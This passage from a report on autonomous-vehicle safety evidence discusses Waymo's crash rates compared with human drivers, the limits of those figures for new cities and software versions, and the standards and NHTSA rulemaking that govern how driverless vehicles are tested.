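The difference between Waymo and human drivers also varied by city. IIHS found the largest reduction in Phoenix, where Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% above the human one. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of San Francisco's smaller difference. Waymo began limited service in Austin only in 2024, and IIHS describes the sample there as relatively small. If the Austin figure came from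 five crashes, for instance, Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from a third of the human rate to nearly two and a half times the human rate.

### New cities and new software

Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the driverless vehicles they studied. The overall figure of 68% is a poor forecast for a company that wants to open in another city. Waymo's crash rate was 24% of the human rate in Phoenix and 65% in San Francisco, and a new city could fall outside that range. Another 50 million miles in Phoenix would make the Phoenix figure more precise but would give no evidence about driving in snow. The number and variety of cities in the record limit a forecast for a new city more than the number of miles does.

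The record also combines every software version Waymo used over three and a half years. After a software change, the record is still a reason to expect good performance, especially if the change is small, but it can't rule out new weaknesses in the new version.

Waymo could detect a large change soon after release. Suppose a new version doubled the crash rate from 1.28 to 2.56 per million miles. Over 7.8 million miles, the old version would average 10 crashes and the new one 20. If the company treated 16 or more crashes as a warning, it would detect the doubling about 84% of the time, and it would get a false alarm about 5% of the time if the rate had not changed. In mid-2026, Waymo drove that far in about two weeks. A company with a hundredth of Waymo's fleet would need about four years. Even for Waymo, the warning would come from crashes after release, so it would not help with the decision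 to release the version.

A vehicle with a low crash rate can also be dangerous in other ways. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to recognise flares and traffic cones. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, someone may die as a result, but the death would not count towards the robotaxi's crash rate.

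Outsiders can't calculate a comparable crash rate for most other companies, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily. IIHS considers the present data system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless vehicles. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become unworkable as incidents increase.

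### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards and laws differ in the evidence they call for. Some describe scenarios that a vehicle should handle. Others set a level of safety, and a company might use a crash rate as evidence that its vehicle meets that level. Others call for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Standard or rule | What it asks for |
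|---|---|
| ISO 34502 | Scenarios |
| UL 4600 | A reasoned safety case |
| UN regulation on automated lane-keeping | Scenarios, with an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A level of safety relative to human drivers |
| Planned US performance standards | Tests of driving skills, with measures of safety outcomes |

ISO 34502 is an international standard for scenario-based testing. Liu and colleagues describe it as part of the work on the safety of the intended functionality, which deals with dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. Adversarial search can suggest new scenarios for these tests. If a vehicle passes them all, the tester can conclude only that it handled those scenarios, unless they can justify an assumption about the cases in between.

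UL 4600 sets out methods for assessing a vehicle's whole safety case. A company could use both kinds of simulation in its safety case. For a new city, it might use a traffic model fitted to local recordings to argue that the crash rate is low enough, and also argue that it has repaired the avoidable failures exposed by adversarial traffic. An assessor could then ask how the estimated crash rate changes if local drivers leave smaller gaps, whether the adversarial traffic can expose a flaw planted in the software, and whether the company repeated both tests after its last repair. Waymo has published its approach to showing the "absence of unreasonable risk". Liu and colleagues say this approach covers hazards from the system's design, driving behaviour and operation in service.

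Xiao and colleagues used the "careful and competent" driver from the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping to decide whether a crash was avoidable. Britain's Act covers automated vehicles in general, and requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This benchmark is stricter than the average human crash rate, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. It is also harder to measure, because police crash records don't sort drivers by how careful they are. A company could use a model of a careful driver instead, but the share of crashes that such a driver would avoid depends heavily on which model it uses.

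The United States does not yet have performance standards for automated driving. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary evaluation programme (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. At the end of July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry consortium to gather data for the first performance standards (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026).

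NHTSA has allowed Zoox, another robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The exemption covers equipment rules, such as those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility, and Zoox still needs permission from individual states. Hunton notes that NHTSA can expand what the vehicles may do as the technology matures, so the release can be gradual, with evidence from a small fleet informing the decision to allow a larger one. In Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026), the head of NHTSA describes the agency's approach as guidance and strong enforcement while it writes the performance requirements.

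NHTSA expects to identify driving skills that it can assess with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It also plans to choose measures that predict and track safety outcomes. Repeatability will be difficult even with fixed scenarios, since Autoware sometimes passed a case on one run and failed it on another. A standard would have to state how many times to run each case and how many failures to allow.

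Adversarial traffic is harder still to fit into such a standard, because an adversary trained against each vehicle gives each company a different test. If NHTSA used one fixed adversary, the test would be easier to repeat, but companies could tune their software to that adversary. NHTSA could instead fix the training method, the search budget and the permitted actions, and have an outside tester train a new adversary for every vehicle. Two training runs might still find different failures in the same vehicle, so the standard would also need a rule for how many runs to make and what to do when their results differ.
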